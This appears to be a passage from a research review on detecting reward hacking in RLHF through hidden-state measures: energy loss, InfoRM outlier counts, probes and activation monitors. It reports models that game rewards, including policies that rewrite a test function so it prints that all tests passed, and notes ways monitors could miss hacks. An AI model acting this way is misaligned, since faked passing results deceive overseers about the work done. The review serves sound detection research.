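Even without the theorem, the role of a hidden state's size in the network depends on whether it is measured before or after the final normalisation. Miao and colleagues do not specify which they did, and their ICML slides repeat the definition without adding this detail. The code promised in the paper's abstract could settle the question, but no repository appears to be public.

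The definition refers to the output of a layer, which suggests measuring energy before the final normalisation. But it would be easy to measure after it by accident. Hugging Face's Transformers library can return a list of hidden states for a Llama model, and the last one has already gone through the final normalisation. Subtracting its energy from that of the state before it would compare a normalised vector with an unnormalised one.

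If energy is measured before normalisation, it can change without affecting the text, because normalisation removes a vector's overall size. For example, halving every entry of the output vector (2, −1, 1) would lower its energy from 4 to 2 and raise energy loss by 2, but the model would behave as before.

EPPO's penalty does not directly train a policy to rescale its last hidden state, which might otherwise be an easy way to avoid the penalty and keep hacking. The penalty is part of the reward, and PPO uses the reward only to make some answers more likely than others. Hacked answers also became less common under EPPO, which suggests that the policies did not avoid the penalty in this way.

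### Energy and confidence

Whether a change in energy before normalisation affects the output depends on the direction of the change. Suppose a hidden state has three entries, and the unembedding matrix uses the first two as the logits of two tokens and gives the third zero weight. The model uses RMSNorm, which divides each entry by the root mean square of all three.

| Hidden state | Energy | Root mean square | Probability of the first token |
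|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 1.29 | 68% |
| (2, 1, 4) | 7 | 2.65 | 59% |

The third entry has no logit of its own, but it makes the vector larger, so normalisation shrinks the two useful entries. The first token is still the most likely, but its probability is lower.

Language models have learned to use this mechanism. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons", which are units in the feed-forward part of the final layer that add large vectors to the hidden state, almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. In GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 entries, about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the logits.

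To find out how entropy neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation held fixed, so that it could not adjust to the change in the vector's size. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The entropy neurons therefore acted largely through normalisation.

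Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in LLaMA2 7B, one of the models in which Miao and colleagues measured energy loss. These neurons may offer another explanation for the gradual rise in energy loss during RL. If RL makes them less active, the output vector shrinks, energy loss rises and the model becomes more confident. Entropy usually falls during RL even when training is going well, so at least part of the rise could reflect growing confidence instead of lost relevance. Nobody appears to have tested this in RLHF, but a researcher could record entropy and the activity of these neurons alongside energy loss.

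Growing confidence probably does not fully explain the higher energy loss of hacked answers. Stolfo and colleagues found that when text repeats itself, entropy neurons make the model less confident about the next token, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake. They do this by adding to the hidden state, so repetition should increase output energy and reduce energy loss. Yet GPT-4 labelled some repetitive answers as hacked. Either other changes outweighed the effect of these neurons, or the repetitive answers did not share the higher energy loss of hacked answers in general.

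### Energy and sparsity

If the measurement comes after normalisation, output energy has a different meaning. Normalisation gives every vector about the same L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L1 norm then measures how evenly the activity is spread. The vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have an L2 norm of 2, but their L1 norms are 4 and 2. For a vector with 4,096 entries and an L2 norm of 64, the L1 norm can be anywhere from 64, if one entry holds all the activity, to 4,096, if every entry is equally large. (The learned scale that follows normalisation stretches some entries more than others, so the L2 norm is not exactly constant in real models.)

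A drop in output energy would then mean that the final hidden state had become sparser, with more of its activity in fewer entries. Sparsity also changes for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that the final hidden state becomes sparser when a model receives a harder input. The paper's main measure of sparsity is the share of the sum of squares that comes from the largest entries. For the largest quarter of the entries, this share is 25% for (1, 1, 1, 1) and 100% for (2, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying a vector by a constant does not change the share.

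Jin and colleagues varied difficulty in several ways. In Qwen2.5-7B, sparsity rose steadily over the five difficulty levels of the mathematics problem set MATH-500. In Qwen2.5-3B, it rose when they added 5 or 10 wrong options to 10-option multiple-choice questions, and when a passage in the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training. It also rose as they lengthened the prompt from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The extra answer options also made the prompts longer, so difficulty may not explain all of their effect.

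The pattern is clear for averages over many inputs but noisy for individual ones. On 10,000 problems from a larger mathematics dataset, every correlation between sparsity and difficulty had a p-value below $10^{-117}$. With that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 would be enough to produce such a p-value, yet it would account for only about 5% of the variation between problems.

A developer who measures energy after normalisation should therefore use the same prompts at every checkpoint, because a batch of harder prompts could raise energy loss without any hacking. Prompt difficulty could also distort the comparison between hacked and normal answers, since the policy may hack more often on prompts that are difficult for it. However, Jin and colleagues measured the last token of the prompt, whereas energy loss is averaged over the tokens of the answer, so their findings may not fully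 apply.

Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial facts and followed its hidden states through training. The states first became sparser, then denser for the kinds of input the model had mastered. If stock phrases behave like mastered material, a policy that writes them constantly should have denser hidden states and lower energy loss. But Miao and colleagues found higher energy loss in answers full of such phrases, so sparsity is not a simple explanation for their results either.

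Researchers could separate these explanations by recording the L2 norm of the state before normalisation and the ratio of its L1 norm to its L2 norm. The product of the two is the energy. The L2 norm measures overall size, while the ratio measures how evenly the activity is spread, with a value of 2 for (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for (2, 0, 0, 0). If only the L2 norm differed between hacked and normal answers, that would rule out sparsity as the explanation, while a difference in only the ratio would rule out size.

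### Large changes in the final layer

Miao and colleagues suggest that the final layer gives the clearest signal because it holds richer information about meaning. Another possibility is that the final layer changes the hidden state more than the layers before it, so the effects of training are easier to see there. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured how far each layer turns the hidden state, using

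$$\Psi_\ell=\frac{1-\cos(h_{\ell-1},h_\ell)}{2}$$

This value is 0 if the layer leaves the vector's direction unchanged and 1 if it reverses it. In a 3.4-billion-parameter model they trained themselves, the average was 0.024 for the second-to-last layer and 0.076 for the last, or turns of about 18 and 32 degrees. They found similar jumps at or near the end of eight publicly available models, including DeepSeek-7B, which Miao and colleagues also used.

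The jump grows during ordinary pretraining, when there is no reward to hack. Shibata and colleagues measure it as the increase in $\Psi$ from the second-to-last layer to the last, multiplied by 100. In Pythia 1B, it rose from 1.0 a fifth of the way through pretraining to 11.2 at the end. The number of updates matters as well as the amount of text. Of two small models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, one had a jump of 1.9 after 20,000 large updates, and the other had a jump of 7.2 after 200,000 smaller ones. Supervised fine-tuning hardly changed the jump in the 3.4-billion-parameter model, from 5.2 to 5.1.

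A model does not need this jump to work well. When Shibata and colleagues added a penalty that removed it during pretraining, the 3.4-billion-parameter model's average score on nine benchmarks rose slightly, from 60.2 to 60.8. The size of the final layer's contribution therefore depends partly on pretraining, and energy loss might behave differently in a model trained with such a penalty. These measurements concern the hidden state's direction, not its energy, so they do not show whether energy loss also rises during pretraining. Calculating energy loss on the same text at each public Pythia checkpoint would test this.

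## Signs of reward hacking inside the reward model

Energy loss is computed from the policy's activations, but the policy exploits flaws in the reward model, which has its own hidden states. Wang and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, link hacking to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If hacking usually happens this way, the reward model's hidden states for a hacked answer should lie far from those for its training data, and a developer could use that distance to detect hacking. Measuring disagreement within an ensemble relies on the same idea but requires several reward models.

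There is good evidence that unfamiliar text makes reward scores less reliable. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on answers from 17 language models and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. On new prompts answered by the same 17 models, one reward model's rankings correlated at 0.705 with ArmoRM's (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order). When the answers came from four other language models, the correlation fell to 0.587. No policy had yet been trained against the reward model, so changing which models wrote the answers was enough to cause the drop.

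Reward models also make mistakes on familiar text. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found persistent biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. Long and flattering answers are common in preference data. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that small changes to an input that preserve its meaning can substantially reduce a reward model's accuracy, sometimes to well below chance. A detector of unfamiliar answers can therefore catch only some reward hacking.

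### InfoRM's compressed vector

A standard reward model computes its score directly from a hidden state with thousands of entries. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, inserted a much shorter latent vector between the two. In the later experiments it has 128 or 256 entries, and a small network turns it into the reward. The aim is for this vector to keep only what matters to people's preferences:

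$$\max\; I(S;Y)-\beta\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

Here $X$ is the text, $S$ is the latent vector and $Y$ is the person's choice between two answers. The first term is the information the vector carries about the choice. The second is the information it carries about the text beyond what relates to the choice, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. This trade-off is called an information bottleneck.

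Neither term is easy to calculate, so the training uses an approximation. For each answer, the model produces a mean and a variance for every latent entry and draws the entry from the corresponding bell curve. The first term becomes the usual Bradley–Terry objective. The second becomes the KL divergence between each entry's bell curve and a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. For an entry with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the divergence is

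$$\tfrac12\,(m^2+v-1-\log v)$$

An entry that always has mean 0 and variance 1 incurs no penalty but carries no information about the answer. An entry with mean 2 and variance 0.1 incurs a penalty of 2.7 nats, or 0.27 points of the objective when $\beta$ is 0.1. Training will keep such an entry only if it improves the predictions of people's choices by more than the penalty. Details that don't affect those choices, such as the name of a character in a story, should therefore disappear from the vector.

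The bottleneck retains information that helps predict raters' choices, whether their reasons are good or bad. If raters tend to choose longer answers, information about length can survive the compression. The vector may also lose the difference between true and false answers if raters rarely check facts. Even so, policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than policies trained with a standard reward model, so the compression seems to reduce length bias in practice.

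It also helps reward models generalise, though only modestly. Miao and colleagues tested four models in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) and found that InfoRM raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points on RewardBench and by 0.4 to 1.2 on RM-Bench. On test data from the same source as the training data, accuracy mostly changed by no more than half a point.

### Counting outliers with MOP

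The 2025 paper uses InfoRM's latent vectors to calculate the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), which is the share of the policy's answers that are statistical outliers compared with the SFT model's answers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run a set of the SFT model's answers through InfoRM, and calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of their latent vectors.
2. For each answer from the policy, with latent vector $s$, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, $d^2=(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$.
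3. Convert $d^2$ into a p-value, the probability that a chi-squared variable with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has entries would exceed it.
4. Count the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01.

Suppose the latent vector has two uncorrelated entries, with variances of 4 and 1 among the SFT answers. A policy's answer differs from the mean by 4 in the first entry and 3 in the second. Its squared distance is

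$$d^2=\frac{4^2}{4}+\frac{3^2}{1}=13$$

With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is $e^{-13/2}\approx0.0015$, so the answer counts as an outlier. An answer that differs from the mean by 5 in the first entry and 0 in the second has the same Euclidean distance from the mean, 5. But its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 6.25 and its p-value is 0.044, so it is not an outlier. SFT answers vary more in the first entry, so a large difference there is less surprising.

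If the SFT answers follow a bell curve, about 1% of them will be outliers by this definition, so a healthy run should start with a MOP of about 0.01.

Implementing only these four steps may give different values from those in the paper, because two footnotes describe further processing. One mentions a "locality-preserving mapping" of the latent vectors that makes hacked answers stand out more, but gives no formula for it. An invertible linear mapping would leave every Mahalanobis distance unchanged, so this one must either be nonlinear or discard some dimensions. The other describes a filter that removes the most extreme samples to bring the distribution closer to a bell curve. Removing extreme SFT answers also reduces the estimated variances, which makes the policy's answers look more unusual.

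### Outliers during training

Miao and colleagues tested whether hacked answers are outliers in Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled the hacked answers using the same criteria as in the energy-loss study. In all four models and on all 15 datasets, the hacked answers tended to be much further from the SFT answers than the policy's normal answers. The paper shows this difference in histograms but doesn't report an AUROC or a false-alarm rate.

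In a comparison on Llama2-7B, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked answers from normal ones. The two groups overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all answers.

During RL with a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply as clusters of outliers appeared in the latent space. Miao and colleagues plotted MOP over training for all four models on three datasets, and for Llama2-7B on all 15. With InfoRM as the reward model, MOP stayed much lower.

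They then used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B with a standard reward model. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy substantially better than one trained to the end, and better than one trained with a KL penalty. But any rule that stopped this run before its late decline would have helped. Comparing MOP with stopping at a fixed step, or at the peak of a held-out score, would show how much MOP itself contributed.

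MOP also helped with choosing $\beta$. It rose sharply late in training when $\beta$ was below 0.1, but not when $\beta$ was 0.1 or higher. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 also gave the best win rates, so in this case a developer could have found a good setting without a judge.

The forerunner of MOP is the Cluster Separation Index (CSI) from the 2024 InfoRM paper. To calculate it, one groups the policy's answers into clusters in the latent space, multiplies the number of answers in each cluster by the distance from its centre to the nearest SFT answer, and adds up the results. If 70 answers form a cluster 0.1 units from the nearest SFT answer and 30 form another 2 units away, the CSI is 7 + 60 = 67. With twice as many answers in the same places, it would be 134, so values are comparable only between samples of the same size. MOP avoids this problem because it is a proportion.

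In a run with a standard reward model on the Anthropic-Helpful dataset, CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and then stayed high. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring CSI involves some delay and requires running the models on test prompts.

### A penalty on the distance

Miao and colleagues also turned the Mahalanobis distance into a training penalty, information bottleneck latent (IBL) regularisation:

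$$\hat r = r-\gamma\,\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

With the recommended $\gamma$ of 0.1, the answer in the example, at a distance of $\sqrt{13}\approx3.6$, would lose 0.36 points of reward. A KL penalty restricts the probability of each token, whereas IBL lets the policy change its wording as long as the answer's latent vector stays close to those of the SFT answers.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred Llama3-8B trained with InfoRM and IBL, and how often it preferred the alternative. The remaining comparisons were ties.

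| Alternative | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM without a penalty | 26% / 21% | 44% / 18% | 26% / 22% | 42% / 17% |
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | 62% / 17% | 32% / 26% | 50% / 11% | 32% / 25% |
| Standard reward model with a KL penalty | 71% / 7% | 42% / 19% | 59% / 9% | 42% / 18% |

IBL added little to InfoRM on the two datasets of mostly ordinary requests, where InfoRM alone had already prevented visible hacking. It helped more on the two safety datasets, where InfoRM alone still declined late in training. Without IBL, InfoRM narrowly lost to a standard reward model with a KL penalty on both safety datasets, with win rates of 25% against 27% on one and 24% against 27% on the other. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's claim that InfoRM consistently outperforms existing approaches is therefore too strong, although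 InfoRM with IBL did beat the standard model with a KL penalty in every case.

MOP also stayed low under IBL, but this is weak evidence because training penalised MOP, just as EPPO penalises energy loss. The paper's comparison of hacking under InfoRM and other reward models, including ensembles, has the same problem. To save money, the researchers looked for outliers in InfoRM's latent space instead of having GPT-4 label the answers. Win rates and labels from GPT-4 are better evidence because they do not depend on the latent space.

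The paper also gives a theoretical argument for IBL. Many reward models could fit the same preference data. Under certain assumptions, subtracting the penalty amounts to scoring each answer with the least favourable of these models, which is a cautious choice. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of the latent vector and that the SFT model wrote the answers in the preference data. The argument explains why such a penalty is reasonable, but it does not describe the system tested in the experiments, where InfoRM used a multi-layer network to calculate the reward and the preference data came from Anthropic's public datasets, whose answers other models had written.

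### Good outliers and hidden hacks

The mismatch between the SFT answers and the preference data also affects MOP. The reason to look inside the reward model is that its scores are unreliable on text unlike its training data, but MOP measures how far an answer is from the SFT model's answers. An answer could be unlike anything the SFT model writes and still resemble thousands of answers in the preference data. Measuring distance from the preference data as well would show which distance matters more.

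A good answer can also be an outlier, since RL is meant to produce better answers than the SFT model does. In a latent space with 128 entries, a typical SFT answer has a squared distance of about 128, and the threshold for an outlier is about 168. If training shifted every entry by a little over half a standard deviation, about half the answers would become outliers, whether the shift was good or bad. In the experiments, normal answers mostly stayed near the SFT answers, and policies trained with InfoRM improved while MOP remained low. Useful learning therefore caused few false alarms in these runs, but longer training or a weaker SFT model could produce a larger shift.

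The assumption that SFT answers follow a bell curve also needs checking. Suppose refusals and ordinary answers form two clusters along one latent entry, centred on −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1. Their overall mean is 0 and variance is 10. An answer at 0 would have a distance of zero, even though almost no SFT answers are there. A needless refusal would also look normal, because it would fall among the justified ones. A developer can check whether about 1% of fresh SFT answers are outliers, but this would not reveal a gap between clusters.

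MOP may miss some hacks even if the bell curve fits well. If the latent vector does not preserve the difference between true and false answers, a policy could start inventing facts without moving in the latent space. MOP could also miss flattery if the SFT model already flatters some users, and GPT-4's labels did not cover flattery here either.

The method also depends on InfoRM. Miao and colleagues found that answers were more scattered in the latent space of a standard reward model, and that outliers there did not reliably correspond to hacking. They made this comparison on two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances, so a standard reward model may still contain a useful signal that other methods could find. For now, a developer who trains with a standard reward model would have to train InfoRM separately to use MOP, and run the policy's answers through both models. If InfoRM supplies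 the reward, its latent vectors are already available and MOP adds little computation.

### The size of the reward model's hidden state

Hong and colleagues looked for a weakness in standard reward models themselves. A standard reward is the product of a weight vector $w$ and the final hidden state $h$, so it depends on the length of each vector and the angle $\psi$ between them:

$$r=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\psi$$

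In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the length of $w$ stayed close to 1 throughout training, so the reward model had to separate preferred answers from rejected ones by changing their hidden states. The distance between the two hidden states grew during training and became more uneven, with a long tail of very large values. Hong and colleagues conclude that widely dispersed hidden-state norms are the main source of over-optimisation. They use "over-optimisation" to mean that a reward model keeps improving on familiar data but not on new data, so their claim is about overfitting in the reward model.

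To limit the dispersion, they added a penalty on the square of the average reward in each training batch. Reward models trained with this penalty agreed best with the gold model on familiar data, new prompts, answers from new models, and new prompts answered by new models. A training objective designed to push the two rewards further apart did worse than the standard one, as their explanation predicts. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each reward model. The gold score stalled in the second half of training with the standard reward model but kept rising with the penalised one.

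These results show that the penalty helps, but they are weaker evidence that dispersed norms cause the problem. The norms in the paper's plots range from about 174 to 186 in one model and 91 to 93 in another. Differences this small change a reward by only a few percent, so most of the difference between two rewards must come from the angle. The paper also gives the wrong gradient for the penalty. Its gradient is proportional to each answer's own reward, which would pull extreme rewards back towards zero, but the gradient of a squared average is the same for every answer in the batch. Rewards of 10 and −10, for example, average to zero and incur no penalty.

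At its strongest setting, the penalty also lowered an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on easy RM-Bench pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Accuracy on pairs with subtle differences rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, so the overall score did not change.

The same experiments suggest another possible warning sign, the effective rank of the hidden states, roughly the number of directions over which they spread. For the standard 8-billion-parameter reward model, it rose from 23.3 on the training data to 33.8 on RM-Bench, but with the penalty it barely changed, from 33.5 to 33.6. A rise in effective rank on the policy's answers might therefore show that they have become unlike the data a standard reward model was trained on. Hong and colleagues did not test whether norms or effective rank can identify hacked answers during RL. Such a test would need little extra compute, because the reward model already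 computes these hidden states whenever it scores an answer.

An outlier count or a rank shows that answers have changed, but not which flaw the policy has found. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model that could make the flaw easier to identify. It computes each reward from a few active factors, and a language model briefly labels each factor and judges whether it raises or lowers the reward. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the correlation between length and reward was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for a standard reward model. If a factor such as formatting or apology grew steadily during RL, a developer would know which answers to read first.

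## Detectors trained to recognise reward hacking in activations

Energy loss measures only the size of a hidden state, using the same formula for every model. Some researchers argue that it is better to use examples to learn which direction or pattern in the activations goes with reward hacking. Huang and colleagues' similarity study supports this view, because it separated hacked from normal answers by direction alone.

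A behaviour can also change a hidden state's direction while barely changing its length (L2 norm). Suppose the length is 100 and hacking adds 10 units at a right angle to the hidden state. The length rises only to about 100.5, but a detector that measures movement in the added direction registers all 10 units. But such a detector needs examples with and without hacking, and it will learn whatever distinguishes them, which may not be the hacking.

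### Probes, directions and sparse autoencoders

The simplest learned detector is a linear probe, which gives each entry of the hidden state $h$ a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

$$p(\text{hack})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that hacked examples get high probabilities and honest ones get low probabilities. With weights of (1, −2) and an offset of 0.5, the hidden state (3, 1) gives a total of 1.5 and a probability of 82%.

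A difference-of-means direction needs no such fitting. It is the average hidden state of the hacked examples minus that of the honest ones, and a new hidden state's score is its projection onto this direction. This works with few examples, but it ignores how much each entry varies. Suppose the averages are (4, 1) for hacked examples and (0, 0) for honest ones, and the two entries vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The direction (4, 1) puts most of its weight on the noisy first entry, so its AUROC is only about 0.62. A linear probe could put nearly all its weight on the second entry and separate the groups almost perfectly. With few examples, however, this flexibility can also lead a probe to fit accidental differences between the groups.

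Sparse autoencoders try to make the activations easier to interpret before anyone builds a detector. A typical one converts a hidden state into a list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_E h+b_E),\qquad \hat h=W_D f$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert f\rVert_1$. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can name, such as criticism or a film title. A probe trained on the features shows which of them matter.

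### An early attempt to read absorbed feedback

In 2024, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used these tools to estimate what a model had learned from feedback during training (*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*). If the reward for a word was positive but the model's activations suggested it was negative, the model had presumably not learned what its trainers intended.

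They used PPO to train three models with 70 to 160 million parameters to continue film reviews. Code computed the reward from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4, so they didn't need a learned reward model. In two other tasks, they used DPO, which also needs no reward model, to make models more helpful and harmless in one task and more toxic in the other.

For the film reviews, Marks and colleagues passed activations from the five layers that had changed most through sparse autoencoders. They measured the distance between the activations for a rated word and those for a neutral word in the same sentence, made it positive for positive words and negative for negative ones, and trained a probe to predict it. The probe's predictions barely followed the ratings, with a Kendall's τ between 0.02 and 0.09. Even the highest value means it ordered only about 55% of word pairs correctly.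 It was better at telling positive words from negative ones, correctly classifying 76% to 82% of the positive words and 84% to 92% of the negative words. It misclassified "precious", for example, scoring it −0.81 although people had rated it 2.7.

In the DPO tasks, the probes distinguished positive from negative examples with at least 99.8% accuracy. But the researchers had chosen which examples counted as positive or negative, so the probes only had to tell, for example, harmless text from harmful text. The models' activations may have contained that distinction before DPO. A probe trained on the original models would have shown how much the feedback added.

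Even a much more accurate probe of this kind could miss reward hacking, because it is designed to detect a mismatch between the reward and what the model has learned. A policy that hacks its reward may have learned that reward very well, including its flaws. The probe would help only if someone examined its features and noticed one that should not matter, such as length.

### A direction for taking shortcuts

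*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (2026) studies a reward that a model could tamper with. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems with GRPO. An answer earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. In some runs, the model could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested this.

Both models tried rewriting the test function from the start, but at first they wrote tests that their own solutions failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they returned to rewriting the test function, this time to print a message that all tests had passed. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, the models returned to hacking sooner, so a shortage of reward from honest solutions seems to have driven the change.

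To look for signs of this in the activations, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator, and being aware of an evaluation. In one shortcut pair, a support worker either closes tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, or fixes the underlying problem. For each concept, they calculated a difference-of-means direction from 60 pairs, using the hidden state at each sentence's last token in layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model. Every direction ranked the two sentences correctly in all of the other 20 pairs.

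The shortcut direction also worked on code. In runs where the model could overwrite the tests, the average shortcut score rose along with the hacking rate, while in runs without this loophole it stayed flat. Hacked answers tended to have clearly higher shortcut scores than other answers, whether correct or incorrect. RL hardly changed the direction. Vectors recalculated from the trained models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original.

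The deception score rose only modestly, and the score for evaluation awareness rose in one model but not the other. Wu and Tang conclude that these models represent hacking mainly as opportunism, not deliberate deception. Alternatively, the deception direction, which comes from first-person sentences about hidden intentions, may not transfer well to code.

The sentence pairs avoid programming. The published examples concern ticket counts, refusal keywords and satisfaction surveys, so the direction probably represents something closer to gaming a measure than to taking shortcuts in general, which makes it more suitable for detecting reward hacking. In all three examples, the dishonest sentence contains "so I can" and the honest one "so I should". This difference in wording could explain some of the perfect accuracy on the held-out pairs, but not why the direction also worked on code.

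Wu and Tang also leave unclear which token supplies the shortcut score. They turn this score into a training penalty and say they read it from the last token of the prompt. A transformer computes the hidden state at that token before the answer begins, so every answer to the same prompt would have the same score. The penalty depends on how far an answer's score exceeds its group's average, and that difference would always be zero. Yet the penalty had a large effect in their experiments, so the code presumably reads the score from tokens in the answer instead.

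The comparison of scores between hacked and other answers does not specify which token the scores were read from. A score read from the prompt could not distinguish a hacked answer from an honest one to the same prompt. Hacked answers might still have higher scores on average if the comparison mixed answers from many training steps, because both the score and the share of hacked answers were higher late in training. Comparing answers to the same prompt at the same step would remove this doubt.

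The best version of the penalty reduced the hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama. It multiplies the reward by $1-2\sigma(z)$ when an answer's score is $z$ standard deviations above its group's average, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a probe's total into a probability. A reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6 for an answer one standard deviation above average, and an answer just above average loses its whole reward. The method therefore also punishes honest answers whose scores are above average. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the test problems after training with the penalty, compared with 1.2% without it and 15.2% after ordinary training with no loophole.

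### Telling two fine-tuned models apart

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao combined sparse autoencoders with linear classifiers in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. For each model, they trained a control adapter on ordinary instructions, a hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, and four more adapters on mixtures of the two. School of Reward Hacks is a dataset of answers that exploit a stated scoring rule, for example by stuffing in keywords.

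The detector works in these steps:

1. Record the hidden states in the last four layers at every token.
2. Pass each layer's hidden states through a sparse autoencoder with 8,000 features.
3. Standardise the features and compress them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most.
4. Use logistic regression, a linear probe, to calculate a probability of hacking for each token and layer.
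5. Average the probabilities over tokens and layers, and flag the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

The researchers trained the detector only on the control and hack adapters, then compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, a detector with 80% recall and 30% precision has an F1 of about 0.44.

| Hacking examples in the fine-tuning data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
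|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were hacked. If 80% of a model's answers were hacked, a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89. The perfect scores in the first row are also puzzling, because F1 is undefined when no answers are hacked and none are flagged. The researchers may have counted honest answers as the class to detect in that row.

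The detector's training labels are a more serious problem. Every token from the hack adapter counted as hacking, even an ordinary word in an honest answer, so the classifier learned to tell two adapters apart. Its average score rose with the share of hacking examples in the data, but a classifier that recognised only the dataset's style would have shown the same rise. The comparison with GPT-4o is better evidence because GPT-4o judged individual answers. Separating hacking from the adapter's other characteristics would require comparing hacked and honest answers from the same adapter.

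These models also learned to hack by imitating examples rather than through RL, where a policy learns behaviour that its reward favours. The main text describes fine-tuning on examples, and although an appendix names GRPO as the algorithm, the paper gives no reward for it to maximise. The results therefore suggest that a detector can recognise a model taught to hack, which may be easier than detecting hacking that develops during RL.

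### A detector built before RL begins

Ordinary probes need labelled examples of hacking, which a developer may not have until the policy starts to hack. Ustaomeroglu and Qu avoid this problem in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (November 2026) by training the detector on invented transcripts before RL begins.

The policy was GPT-OSS-20B, which wrote solutions to competitive programming problems. The program that tested the solutions could be exploited in three ways. A solution could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the process before the checks ran, or alter the test report. The prompt described all three exploits and told the model not to use them. The original model used them in 5 of 1,995 answers. After 360 steps of RL, a text search for the exploits flagged 970 answers to the same problems.

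Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote 1,035 transcripts for training the detector. It used an exploit in 534 of them, considered an exploit but rejected it in 247, and solved the problem without mentioning exploits in 254. Without the rejected exploits, a detector could succeed by flagging any mention of hacking. The researchers ran the transcripts through the original model and recorded its hidden states at layer 11 of 24.

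The detector uses a one-layer transformer, which makes it more elaborate than a linear probe. The transformer reads all the hidden states up to the current token and compresses them into 128 numbers. It learns to make each set of numbers predictable from the previous set, and to make the first number in each set high wherever the text adopts or carries out an exploit. Access to earlier tokens lets it recognise patterns that develop over several words.

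The researchers then froze the detector and applied it to 553 answers from the RL-trained model, of which 278 were hacked. Its AUROC for individual tokens was 0.995, but this excludes passages where the model only considered an exploit, so it covers fairly clear cases. To classify whole answers, they flagged any answer with at least 20 tokens scoring above 0.7. This rule caught all 278 hacked answers and raised 14 false alarms.

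The detector flagged 14 of 275 honest answers, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Half the answers in this test were hacked, and 95% of the alarms were correct. If only 5% of answers were hacked, about half the alarms would be false. The detector's training data included none of the RL-trained model's answers, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the 0.7 threshold after looking at that model's outputs, and they had read some of its answers before writing the instructions for the invented transcripts.

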